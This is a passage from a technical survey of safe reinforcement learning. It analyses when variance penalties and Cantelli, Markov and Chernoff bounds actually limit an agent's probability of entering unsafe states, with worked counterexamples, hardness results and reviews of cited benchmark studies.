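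A variance penalty is therefore dangerous until the agent has learned to keep its mean cost below ℓ. The Cantelli constraint assumes μ ≤ ℓ, so Canary brings the mean cost back to ℓ or below before it works on B.

#### Estimating the constraint from few violations

A designer who can observe C can also record whether it exceeds ℓ. This gives an indicator cost like Geibel and Wysotzki's, and its mean is exactly q. The bound can still help when ε is small, because very few runs then carry any information about q. In a batch of 1,000 runs with q = 0.01, only about ten violate the limit.

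Tangri and Calliess compare methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity that it estimates. For a batch of N runs, they derive these rates for both the constraint and its gradient:

| Constraint | Runs that inform the estimate | Relative variance grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | those with C above ℓ | 1/(qN) |
| CVaR | the worst fraction ε | 1/(εN) |
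| Cantelli | those with any cost, a fraction f | 1/(fN) |

If nearly every run has some cost, as when cost measures energy use, f is close to 1 and the Cantelli estimate stays stable however small ε is. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the contributions of μ and E[C²] don't nearly cancel and that each run's contribution has a bounded relative second moment.

The last assumption matters for rare disasters. Suppose C is 5 in almost every run but 100 in one run out of 500. About two in three batches of 200 runs contain no disaster. In those batches the estimated variance is zero, and the policy appears to satisfy the constraint for any ε, even one below the true q of 0.002. The theorem covers this case only through a constant, which has to be about 100 here. The estimate is stable only if common runs contain enough information about the tail.

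The advantage also disappears if entering U is the only source of cost. Then f equals p, so the Cantelli estimate too has few informative runs.

#### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess test Canary with ε = 0.02 in three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward, and its cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile.

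The comparison includes PPO, which has no safety constraint, CPO with the indicator cost, and two methods that limit CVaR (CPPO and CVaR-CPO). Each method had 30 training runs per environment. The cells below give, in order, the average violation probability over the second half of training, the share of runs that kept that probability at or below 0.02, and the average reward.

| Method | EcoAnt, ℓ = 150 | PointGoal, ℓ = 100 | IcyLake, ℓ = 5.5 |
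|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.002; 100%; 81 | 0.011; 87%; 4.0 | 0.016; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0.038; 0%; 123 | 0.015; 87%; 6.4 | 0.020; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPPO | 0.048; 3%; 48 | 0.045; 47%; 7.3 | 0.354; 0%; 1.0 |
| CPO, indicator cost | 0.030; 0%; 203 | 0.060; 0%; 12.1 | 0.041; 7%; 0.96 |
| PPO | 0.694; 0%; 1,321 | 0.512; 0%; 69.0 | 0.308; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary has the lowest and most stable violation probability in every environment. On PointGoal, it and CVaR-CPO keep the same share of training runs within the limit. Canary's caution reduces its reward, which on EcoAnt is less than half that of CPO, even though CPO misses the target by only one percentage point. In a separate test on IcyLake with ℓ = 15 and a range of values for ε, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of ε.

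The proof only partly explains these results. In every EcoAnt and PointGoal training run, the final policies had B above zero, so they broke the Cantelli constraint, though they mostly satisfied the VaR constraint. Their means were typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, but ε = 0.02 requires 7. The Cantelli bound at those distances is about 0.026 and 0.038, respectively. On IcyLake, the final policies satisfied the Cantelli constraint in 22 of the 30 training runs.

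The same distances show the danger of assuming normally distributed costs. Under that assumption, violations would occur about once in a billion runs on EcoAnt and once in ten million on PointGoal. The measured rates were roughly two million times higher on EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher on PointGoal.

The experiments also don't show how much the variance term contributes, because Canary limits the mean and the variance together and no baseline limits the mean alone with a stricter threshold.

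They also do not measure visits to unsafe states. EcoAnt's cost is energy, which involves no unsafe region. On IcyLake, the limit of 5.5 allows five visits to the ice in every run, so the separation assumption fails if U is the ice. Setting ℓ below 1 would restore the assumption, but C would then be a plain visit count, for which a simpler bound works better. The limit of 100 on PointGoal presumably also allows some time in the hazards.

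### Bounds from the mean alone

That simpler bound, which doesn't involve the variance, is Markov's inequality. If C is never negative, then P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ μ/ℓ, because runs where C reaches ℓ contribute at least ℓ × P(C ≥ ℓ) to the mean μ.

Cantelli's bound is smaller than Markov's exactly when σ² is less than μ(ℓ − μ). For μ = 5 and ℓ = 25, this threshold is 100, so the two bounds are equal at σ = 10. At σ = 5, Cantelli's bound is 0.059 and Markov's is 0.20.

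Now let C be the visit count and let ℓ = 1. The event C ≥ 1 is "at least one visit", so Markov's inequality gives the familiar limit p ≤ μ. Cantelli's inequality can never improve on this. A visit count is a whole number, so C² is at least C in every run. The mean of C² is then at least μ, which makes σ² at least μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). This is the point at which the bounds are equal, and any larger variance makes Cantelli's bound the worse one. (If μ is 1 or more, neither inequality gives a useful bound.)

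When every run has at most one visit, both bounds equal p. When visits last longer, Cantelli's bound can be much worse than Markov's. Suppose a policy enters U in one run out of a hundred and stays for ten steps. Its mean count is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. Markov's bound is 0.1, Cantelli's is 0.55, and the true p is 0.01.

The argument works for any cost return that is always either zero or at least ℓ, because C² is then at least ℓC. Variance can therefore improve the bound only if some runs have costs strictly between 0 and ℓ, for example when the cost penalizes driving close to an obstacle or heating up an engine before anything unsafe happens. The Cantelli estimate is also stable for these dense costs.

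#### Limiting the probability or the mean count

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much reward an agent loses if it limits p by limiting the mean visit count. In their setting, each run has a fixed number of states H. They compare the requirement p ≤ ε with the requirement that the average fraction of time outside U be at least 1 − ε/H, which is equivalent to a mean visit count of at most ε.

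The limit on the mean count implies the limit on p but not the reverse, since long visits raise the mean count. They can raise it only so far, however. An unsafe run has at most H unsafe states, so the mean count is at most Hp. Any policy with p ≤ ε therefore has a mean count of at most Hε. Let R_p be the highest expected reward under the limit on p, and R_c the highest under the strict limit on the mean count. Chen and colleagues prove

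R_c ≤ R_p ≤ R_c + Λε(H − 1)/H.

Here Λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict limit, the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer lowers the required fraction of safe time. Raising the limit on the mean count from ε to Hε lowers the required fraction by ε(H − 1)/H, which gives the last term. With Λ = 20, ε = 0.05 and H = 100, the reward loss is at most 0.99.

The upper bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy, at least approximately. A small ε doesn't guarantee a small loss, because Λ depends on ε and can be large when safety is hard to achieve. When ε = 0, the two problems are the same.

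Training with a limit on p requires knowing how p changes with the policy. Chen and colleagues derive this gradient and test it on a simulated lunar lander that must keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the run. With a target of 95% safe runs, their better method averages 95.3%, compared with 89.0% when training limits the cumulative cost and 84.3% when it has no constraint. On a car-navigation benchmark, their method reaches 99.1% safe runs with a return of 14.6, while limiting the cumulative cost gives 89.4% safe runs with a return of 7.9.

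The paper attributes its better results to its theorem, but the theorem supports only part of that explanation. A policy that met the strict limit on the mean count would be safe in at least 95% of runs. The lander policy was safe in only 89.0%, so either the experiment used a looser limit or training failed to meet the strict one. The navigation experiment also pairs each constraint with a different learning algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

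### The exponential bound and its link to variance

Chernoff's bound uses an exponential in place of the square in Cantelli's proof. For any β > 0, exp(β(C − ℓ)) is at least 1 when C ≥ ℓ and positive otherwise, so its average is at least P(C ≥ ℓ). This gives

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ exp(−β(ℓ − R_β)), where R_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)].

R_β is a risk-sensitive version of the mean cost μ. It is close to μ for small β and approaches the worst possible cost as β grows.

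Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm for small β connects this measure to the variance. The average of exp(βC) is 1 + βμ + β²E[C²]/2 + …, and its logarithm is βμ + β²(E[C²] − μ²)/2 + …. Dividing by β gives

R_β = μ + (β/2)σ² + (β²/6)m₃ + …,

where m₃ is the mean cubed deviation of C from μ. For the reward return, the corresponding measure is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], which begins μ_G − (β/2)σ_G². The variance-penalised objective with λ = β/2 is therefore an approximation to an objective that comes with its own tail bound.

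For normally distributed costs, the expansion stops at the variance and is exact. The tightest bound is exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/(2σ²)), at β = (ℓ − μ)/σ². With μ = 5 and ℓ = 25, this is 0.14 for σ = 10 and 0.0003 for σ = 5. Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't use the shape of the distribution, gives looser bounds of 0.20 and 0.059.

For other distributions, dropping the higher terms can produce a false bound. The earlier example cost, which is 0 in 80% of runs and 25 in 20%, has μ = 5 and σ = 10. The formula for normal costs gives a bound of 0.14, which is less than the true probability of 0.20. That formula uses β = 0.2, where μ + (β/2)σ² is 15 but R_β is about 17.1. Using the correct R_β gives a valid bound of 0.205.

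At β = 0.01, the expansion is accurate for this cost, but the bound is 0.82, which is nearly useless. The main difficulty with justifying a variance penalty through Chernoff's bound is that the approximation is good for small β, but a strong bound usually needs a larger one.

Raising the cost of some runs without lowering the cost of any other can also reduce the approximation μ + (β/2)σ², though it never reduces R_β. Suppose one policy costs 0 or 20 with equal probability and another always costs 20. At β = 0.4, the approximation is 30 for the first policy and 20 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second, which is never cheaper. The true R_β is about 18.3 for the first and 20 for the second. If the cost limit is 15, minimizing the approximation therefore selects a policy that always exceeds the limit over one that exceeds it half the time.

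The average of exp(βC) can be infinite even when σ² is finite, if the probability of very large costs falls too slowly as the costs grow. Chernoff's bound then gives no information, but Cantelli's still applies. The average is always finite when runs have limited length and costs are bounded.

#### A bound for one step at a time

*Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) applies the exponential bound to single steps instead of whole runs. It uses a non-negative cost that is at least some fixed positive amount in every unsafe state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted future cost from state s under a given policy, including the cost of s itself. V(s) is then at least that amount in every unsafe state, so there is a positive threshold b such that every state with V(s) ≤ b is safe.

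Suppose that from every state with V ≤ b, the risk measure R_β of V at the next state is at most some a below b. Chernoff's bound then limits the probability that the next state has V above b to

exp(−β(b − a)).

Call this limit h. If the noise is independent from step to step, a run that starts in the set V ≤ b stays there for n steps with probability at least (1 − h)ⁿ. The set contains no unsafe states, so p is at most 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ over that horizon. With β(b − a) = 7, h is about 0.0009, and over 100 steps p is at most about 0.087. (The proposition is worded for the smaller set V ≤ a, but the proof covers the set V ≤ b.)

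This theorem bounds visits, but it depends on the spread of V at the next state. A policy whose total return has high variance can still meet the condition, as long as no single step is likely to lead to a much worse position. The condition must hold in every state of the set, whereas Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and variance of whole runs.

Lederer and colleagues use the condition as a filter that replaces any preferred action that fails it with the closest action that passes. They prove that if the *average* of V at the next state is always below some level lower than b, the condition holds for a small enough β. As with the variance expansion, a small β weakens the guarantee. If β(b − a) is only 0.1, h is 0.90, so the agent could leave the set at almost every step without violating the bound. If β is too large, there may be no action that passes the filter.

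The filter was tested on a simulated running robot that has a speed limit and whose exact body mass is unknown. As β rises, violations of the limit become rarer and the average reward falls. The implementation enforces the filter's condition through a penalty, so the robot can still break it. The body mass presumably stays the same throughout a run. If so, the errors at different steps aren't independent, and the formula for n steps doesn't strictly apply.

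## Counterexamples: lower variance with more unsafe visits

Each example below refutes the comparison claim by violating a condition under which variance tracks visits to U. The numbers are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

### Certain failure

Suppose one policy enters U in every run and always returns 10. Another enters U in a tenth of its runs, returning 0 in those runs and 100 in the rest. The second policy has a mean return of 90 and a variance of 900, so it scores 90 − 900λ on the variance-penalised objective. The first has zero variance and scores 10 for every λ. When λ is above about 0.089, an agent maximising this objective chooses the first policy, even though it enters U ten times as often.

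This example violates the condition that p stay below one half. The same thing happens with costs when the mean cost is above the limit. As before, requiring a mean return of at least, say, 50 would exclude the failing policy.

That remedy doesn't work if the unsafe policy also has the highest mean. Geibel and Wysotzki study such a case, in which a controller sets the outflow F of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward at each step is −(F − 0.8)². A run ends in failure if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

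A policy that always sets F to 0.8 returns 0 in every run, whatever the level. No policy has a higher mean or a lower variance, so it is optimal for every λ. Yet with the inflows that Geibel and Wysotzki specify, the average level after four steps is 0.74, and about 30% of runs are above 0.75 then. This example violates the condition that a visit to U must change the mean of the return or add noise to it.

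Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an earlier risk-sensitive algorithm on the tank. This algorithm gives different weights to outcomes that are better than expected and outcomes that are worse. It found the constant-outflow policy, and changing its caution setting made no difference.

### Variance from good outcomes

A variance penalty can also make the agent reject a safe policy because it occasionally earns a very high return. Suppose a safe policy returns 50 in 90% of runs and 150 in the other 10%. An unsafe policy returns 50 in 80% of runs and 30 in the other 20%, in which it enters U. The safe policy's worst return equals the unsafe policy's best, but its variance is 900, compared with 64 for the unsafe policy. The agent chooses the unsafe policy once λ exceeds about 0.017. This example violates the condition that the policies' safe runs have equal variance, since V_S is 900 for the safe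 policy and 0 for the unsafe one.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, object that the penalty treats variance from positive and negative feedback the same. They keep the objective unchanged and instead change which past experiences the agent replays, or learns from again. Their agent replays actions with highly variable rewards more often, and for those actions it replays the worst experiences so far. If each policy in the example were a single action, heavy replay would move the estimated value of the safe one towards 50 and that of the unsafe one towards 30, so the agent would choose the safe one. But the method relies on variance in immediate rewards, so it would not detect a dangerous state whose rewards are constant.

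Another reply is to penalise only bad outcomes. The semivariance does this by averaging the squared shortfall below the mean, counting any result above the mean as zero. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, study this penalty and two others, the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) and a penalty on results below a fixed threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 50, the three penalties have the following values.

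| Penalty | Safe policy | Unsafe policy | Agent prefers the unsafe policy when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 900 | 64 | λ > 0.017 |
| Semivariance | 90 | 51.2 | λ > 0.36 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 18 | 6.4 | λ > 1.21 |
| Average shortfall below 50 | 0 | 4 | never |

(The values of λ aren't comparable between rows, because the first two penalties are in squared units.)

The semivariance still penalises the safe policy more. Its occasional return of 150 raises the mean to 60, so the ordinary runs count as 10 below the mean. A fixed threshold avoids this because good runs don't change it.

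None of these penalties helps with the tank. They all depend on the return, and the constant-outflow policy has the best possible return in every run.

### Clustered visits

A designer might instead penalise the variance of the visit count. In this subsection, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that count.

Suppose a robot can take two routes that earn the same reward. On the first, it gets stuck in U for ten steps in 1% of runs. On the second, it crosses a corner of U for one step in 10% of runs. Both routes average 0.1 visits to U, but the variance of the number of visits is 0.99 on the first, as found earlier, and 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09 on the second. Any penalty on this variance favours the second route, where the robot is ten times as likely to enter U. Lower variance doesn't imply a lower chance of entering U here because the gap between safe and unsafe runs is ten visits on the first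 route and only one on the second.

The effect is general. The runs that enter U average μ/p visits each, so their mean squared count is at least (μ/p)². All other runs contribute zero. The mean squared count over all runs, which is μ² + σ², is therefore at least p(μ/p)² = μ²/p. Rearranging gives

p ≥ μ²/(μ² + σ²).

The two sides are equal when every unsafe run has the same number of visits, as on each route here. The bound is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99) = 0.01 on the first route and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1 on the second.

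At a fixed mean, then, lowering the variance raises the lower bound on p. For μ up to 1, the variance of a visit count is at least μ(1 − μ), as the comparison with Markov's inequality showed. At that minimum, the lower bound equals μ, which is also the upper bound from Markov's inequality, so p must equal μ. Among policies with the same mean count of at most 1, one with the smallest possible variance therefore has the highest possible visit probability.

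The second route is ten times worse if a single step in U destroys the robot. If damage instead builds up evenly with time spent in U, the two routes cause the same damage on average.

### Deliberate loss

Now suppose that, in the gambling example of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the gamble for 0 or 1 is safe and taking the sure 0 afterwards (action a₃ in their paper) means entering U. The unsafe label is added here, since their paper is about computation and doesn't mark any action as unsafe.

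| Choice after the gamble | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sure 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sure 1 after losing, sure 0 after winning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sure 0 after losing, sure 1 after winning | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always the sure 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first policy scores 1.5 − λ/4, and the second scores 1 for every λ. When λ exceeds 2, the agent prefers the second policy, so it enters U whenever it has won the gamble and gives up a reward of 1. It never earns more than it would by always taking the sure 1. This example violates the condition that the rewards in U must be unrelated to the agent's earlier luck.

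A short calculation shows when this can happen. Let μ and σ² again describe the return, and slightly raise the return of a few runs that currently return g. Per unit of probability and of extra reward, the mean rises by 1 and the variance changes by 2(g − μ). The score therefore changes by

1 − 2λ(g − μ),

which is negative for any run already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With μ = 50 and λ = 0.1, extra reward lowers the score of a policy if it goes to runs that already have more than 55. An agent that has 60 in hand would rather crash, if a crash simply ends the run, than safely collect another 10.

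Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, prove that this is a general property of the objective. They consider runs of any length with non-negative rewards and no discounting. For every λ above zero, they show how to compute a level of accumulated reward beyond which an optimal policy must minimise the reward it expects to collect from then on. If crashing ends the run, it reduces future reward to zero, so an optimal agent past that level will crash unless it can earn nothing some other way.

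Semivariance can have the same effect. Suppose half of all runs return 0, while the other half have earned 40 and could safely collect 1 more. Collecting it raises the mean from 20 to 20.5 and the semivariance from 200 to about 210, because the runs that return 0 are now further below the mean. For λ above about 0.05, the agent doesn't collect the extra reward. Baier and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that for every λ there is an environment in which the semivariance penalty makes the agent do this.

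For the mean absolute deviation, Baier and colleagues find that when λ is at most ½, some optimal policy always maximises further reward once the run has earned at least the highest achievable mean, rounded up. When λ is above ½, an optimal policy may have to give up reward deliberately. Suppose nine runs in ten earn nothing and the tenth earns an amount the agent controls. The mean absolute deviation is then 1.8 times the mean, so at λ = 0.6 the score is −0.08 times the mean, and the agent does best by earning nothing in the tenth run too. The fixed-threshold penalty never requires the agent to give up reward deliberately. But these results concern reward, and an agent that maximises further reward will still enter U if the reward there is high enough.

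### Plans that the agent would later reject

Deliberate loss is possible because the variance-penalised objective violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for an agent that starts from the state already reached. Standard reinforcement learning relies on this to work out the best action in each state separately. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey chapter from 2020, notes that the principle generally fails for risk-sensitive criteria.

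In the gambling example, an agent that has just won and looks only at the choice ahead takes the sure 1 for every λ, because both options have zero variance. But with λ above 2, its plan at the start was to take the sure 0 after a win. The objective is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would change its plan partway through even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The plan avoids a return of 2 after a win only because a loss would have led to a return of 1. An agent that replans after the gamble ignores the outcome that didn't happen and avoids U, but it scores worse than an agent that commits to the original plan and enters U in half of its runs. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that exponential objectives, such as the one behind Chernoff's bound, don't have this problem, because a modified version of Bellman's equation still gives their optimal policies.

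### How hard it is to find the best policy

Without Bellman's principle, the usual efficient algorithms don't apply. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a mean return above one given level and a variance below another. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even if the agent knows the environment perfectly and runs have a fixed length.

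The proof builds an environment from a version of the subset sum problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Half of all runs end immediately with a return of 0. The other half pass through one state for each number, where the agent chooses whether to gain or lose that amount.

Because half of the runs return 0, the variance is zero only if the other half always return 0 too. This requires the numbers gained and the numbers lost to have equal totals. With 3, 5 and 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, but with 3, 5 and 10, no choice works. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals is known to be NP-hard, so deciding whether zero variance is possible is NP-hard too.

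The difficulty depends partly on how large the rewards are. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and runs last T steps, the running total has at most 2KT + 1 possible values. An environment with 100 states, K = 10 and T = 50 has about 100,000 combinations of state and running total, which a computer can handle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that use these combinations to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance.

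Policies that depend only on the current state and time can't take advantage of this. For them, the problem stays NP-hard even with small numbers, and the proof uses only rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Restricting the agent to these policies prevents deliberate loss in the gambling example, but it makes the best policy harder to find in general.

Piribauer and colleagues study the variance-penalised objective for non-negative rewards and runs without a fixed length. They show that deciding whether the best score reaches a given level is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming any unproven conjecture. They also show that an optimal policy never needs to choose actions at random, though it may need to keep track of the accumulated reward.

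In a related problem, which Piribauer and colleagues can solve in polynomial time, the goal is to find a policy with the lowest variance among those with the highest possible mean return. Using variance only as a tie-breaker also keeps the agent from deliberately giving up return to lower variance, since every candidate has the highest possible mean. It doesn't help in the tank example, where the unsafe policy has both the highest mean and the lowest variance.

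Minimising p directly is also comparatively easy, because with the indicator cost of Geibel and Wysotzki, p is an ordinary expected cost, which standard algorithms can minimise in polynomial time when the model is known. A designer who can say which states are unsafe therefore gains no computational advantage by minimising variance instead.

### Later algorithms

*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) presents an algorithm that always finds the best policy, but it uses the long-run variance of the reward at a single step rather than the variance of the total reward. A policy that earns 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on in every run has a per-step variance of 1, although its total over any fixed number of steps is the same in every run. The algorithm therefore doesn't solve the problem that Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved hard.

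Their main idea also works for the return, however. As in the mean-variance constraint of Montenegro and colleagues, one can replace the variance with the average squared distance from a guess y and then search for the best y. For a fixed y, each return g is worth g − λ(g − y)² regardless of other runs, so ordinary planning works again if the state includes the reward accumulated so far.

Xia and Yu (2025) apply this idea to the return in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm finds the best policy for the current y, sets y to that policy's mean return, and repeats. They prove that it reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds, and a global optimum under an extra condition that a standard investment problem satisfies. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems but only local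 optima for inventory management. The hardness results still hold, because the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Xia and Yu also describe a 2025 method by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that restores Bellman's principle by planning over probability distributions of states instead of single states, but they think it requires too much computation.

A better algorithm doesn't make the objective safer. In the gambling example with λ = 3, suppose Xia and Yu's algorithm starts at y = 1.5. After a win, a final return of 2 scores 2 − 3 × 0.5² = 1.25 and a final return of 1 scores 0.25, so the agent takes the sure reward of 1, which brings its return to 2. It also takes the sure reward after a loss. The mean return is then 1.5, so y doesn't change and the algorithm stops at the policy that never enters U, which scores 0.75.

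If the algorithm starts at y = 1, a return of 2 is worth −1 and a return of 1 is worth 1, so the agent takes the sure 0 after a win. Its mean return is 1, and the algorithm stops again. This policy is the global optimum, with a score of 1, and it enters U in half of all runs. An algorithm that always found the global optimum would therefore enter U just as often.

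## Guarantees from limiting uncertainty about the model

The tail bounds use the true mean and variance of a policy's return, but an agent that is still learning has only an imperfect model. Proofs about model uncertainty therefore concern policies that are safe in every environment within a stated margin of that model. The true environment falls within this margin with probability at least 1 − δ.

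Most of the assumptions are needed to show that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated margins cover its actual errors. The proofs require this to hold simultaneously for every state the agent might visit and at every time. They don't use the variance of the return.

### Certifying one state at a time

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives a proof short enough to follow in full. Its motivating example is a Mars rover that must collect samples without driving onto dangerous ground. The rover knows where each action will take it, but not the safety value g(s) of each state s. Each visit to a state gives it a noisy measurement of g there. U is the set of states where g is below a threshold h.

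The proof assumes that the designer knows a set of safe starting states, a limit τ on the typical size of the noise, and a Lipschitz constant L for g. The values of g at two states a distance d apart therefore differ by at most L × d.

To estimate g(s), the agent averages all measurements taken within some radius ρ of s. With N such measurements, equally weighted, and S states in total, the estimate is within

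β = Lρ + τ(√(1+N)/N) √(2 ln(2S√(1+N)/δ))

of the true value. The first term allows for the measurements having come from nearby states rather than from s itself. The second allows for noise and shrinks as N grows.

These intervals have to hold jointly. For a single state, a standard inequality gives an interval that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ/(2S), even though the agent uses earlier measurements to choose where to measure next. There are 2S intervals because the agent estimates both a reward and a safety value for each state. Their failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Requiring joint coverage widens them only a little because S appears only inside a logarithm. With 400 states, δ = 0.05, τ = 0.04 and N = 25, the noise term is 0.039, compared with 0.025 for a single interval.

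Now suppose that all the intervals hold, and let l(s′) be the lower end of the interval for s′. The algorithm certifies a new state s if some state s′ that it has already certified satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s,s′) ≥ h.

Because the interval holds, g(s′) ≥ l(s′). The Lipschitz assumption then gives g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × d(s,s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × d(s,s′) ≥ h, so s is safe. The starting states are safe by assumption, and each round of certification adds only safe states, so by induction every certified state is safe. The agent moves only between certified states, and its actions always take it where it expects, so it never enters U. (The algorithm also requires a certified route to the new state and back, which keeps the agent out of irrecoverable states.)

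The argument can fail only if some interval fails, so p ≤ δ. The "run" here is the agent's entire lifetime, including learning.

#### One expansion step with numbers

Murali and colleagues use L = 0.08, τ = 0.04, ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 400 states in their grid experiments. Suppose h = 0 and the estimate at a certified cell is 0.21.

After 10 measurements, β is 0.142, so the lower end of the interval is 0.068. For the next cell, at distance 1, the test gives 0.068 − 0.08 = −0.012, so the agent has to stay where it is. If the estimate is still 0.21 after 25 measurements, β is 0.119 and the lower end is 0.091. The test now gives 0.011, so the algorithm certifies the next cell. A cell at distance 2 still fails, because 0.091 − 0.16 is negative.

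Even with unlimited data, β would fall only to 0.08. The estimate at a cell must therefore be at least 0.16 before the algorithm can certify a neighbour from it, and some safe cells may never be certified.

The proof fails if L is set too low. Suppose g drops from 0.21 at the measured cell to −0.05 at the next, as at the edge of a cliff. L should then be at least 0.26. With L = 0.08, the agent certifies the next cell as safe after 25 measurements and enters U. More measurements of the first cell would only increase the agent's confidence that the next cell is safe.

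Murali and colleagues also test the algorithm on a terrain model of a Martian crater region, where slopes above 29° are unsafe. They keep L = 0.08, which requires the slope near this limit to change by no more than about 3.5° from one cell to the next. They don't report whether the terrain satisfies this. Their agent had no violations, and an earlier method they compare it with had one. They report 1,979 certified states, which can't be a count of distinct cells because the grid has only 1,600.

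### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Certifying states is not enough when the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case. The next state is f(x,a) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ, where x is the current state, a is the action and f is unknown. Ideally, the agent would choose a policy whose expected cost is at most ℓ for every f consistent with its data. Checking all such functions is intractable, so the method draws M functions at random and requires the policy to meet the cost limit under each one.

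The draws come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that also gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. The main assumption is that f differs from the initial guess by a function whose norm, a measure of size and roughness, is at most a known number B. Calibration then follows from an existing theorem, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, f stays within a stated number of standard deviations of the prediction for every state and action in every episode (run).

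One of the M draws also has to be close to f. Each draw is within ζ of f everywhere with probability at least

q = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where d is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) increases as ζ shrinks. All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − q)ᴹ, so M = ln δ/ln(1 − q) draws are enough. This number can be enormous. With d = 4 and B = 3, q is at most e⁻¹⁸, and δ = 0.05 requires almost 200 million draws. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst case and find that far fewer draws work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

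The rest of the proof compares f with the close draw. At each step, the two predict normal distributions for the next state with the same spread and with centres at most ζ√d apart. If the cost of a step is at most C_max and an episode lasts T steps, this mismatch changes the expected remaining cost by at most TC_maxζ√d/τ. Over all T steps, the expected costs differ by at most

m = T²C_maxζ√d/τ.

The method requires an expected cost of at most ℓ − m in every draw, including the close one, so the true expected cost is at most (ℓ − m) + m = ℓ. This holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where one δ covers the draws and the other covers calibration. There must also be a policy that is safe, with some margin, under every function allowed at the start, or the agent would have no safe way to begin.

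This guarantee gets weaker as the environment becomes less random, because τ is in the denominator. When the noise is small, even a slight error in f leaves little overlap between the predicted and true next states. With T = 50, C_max = 1, d = 4 and τ = 0.1, a margin of m = 0.05 requires ζ to be one millionth, and halving τ with the same ζ would double the margin.

#### What a limit on expected cost says about visits

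Vignola and colleagues state that their theorem limits the expected cost, not the cost of every run. If each step in U costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the theorem keeps the mean number of visits to U in each episode at or below ℓ, as long as the high-probability event holds. The probability p of visiting U is then also at most ℓ. Allowing for the chance that the event fails, the bound becomes p ≤ ℓ + 2δ.

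This guarantee is weaker than the one for the Mars rover, where δ covers the whole learning process. With ℓ = 0.05, the theorem allows visits to unsafe states in an average of five out of every hundred episodes, even if nothing goes wrong with the model.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. That version also had higher collision costs during training on a real remote-controlled race car. Both versions learn a model from data in the same way, so allowing for errors in that model probably explains the difference.

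The car uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions, instead of the Gaussian process. The calibration theorem doesn't cover ensembles, whose members can all make the same mistake. If every network predicts that the car stops within two metres but it needs three, the car will satisfy the constraint in every model and still hit an obstacle two and a half metres away. The Gaussian process version can also fail if B is too small. The method clips each draw to a region meant to contain f, and if f lies outside that region, clipping can move a good draw away from f.

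### Cantelli's inequality applied to a belief

The variance in Cantelli's inequality can also describe uncertainty about p itself, as it does in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023). The agent in that paper can see which nearby states are unsafe but doesn't know how likely its actions are to lead there. The risk of an action is the probability of visiting U within the next few steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it knows how.

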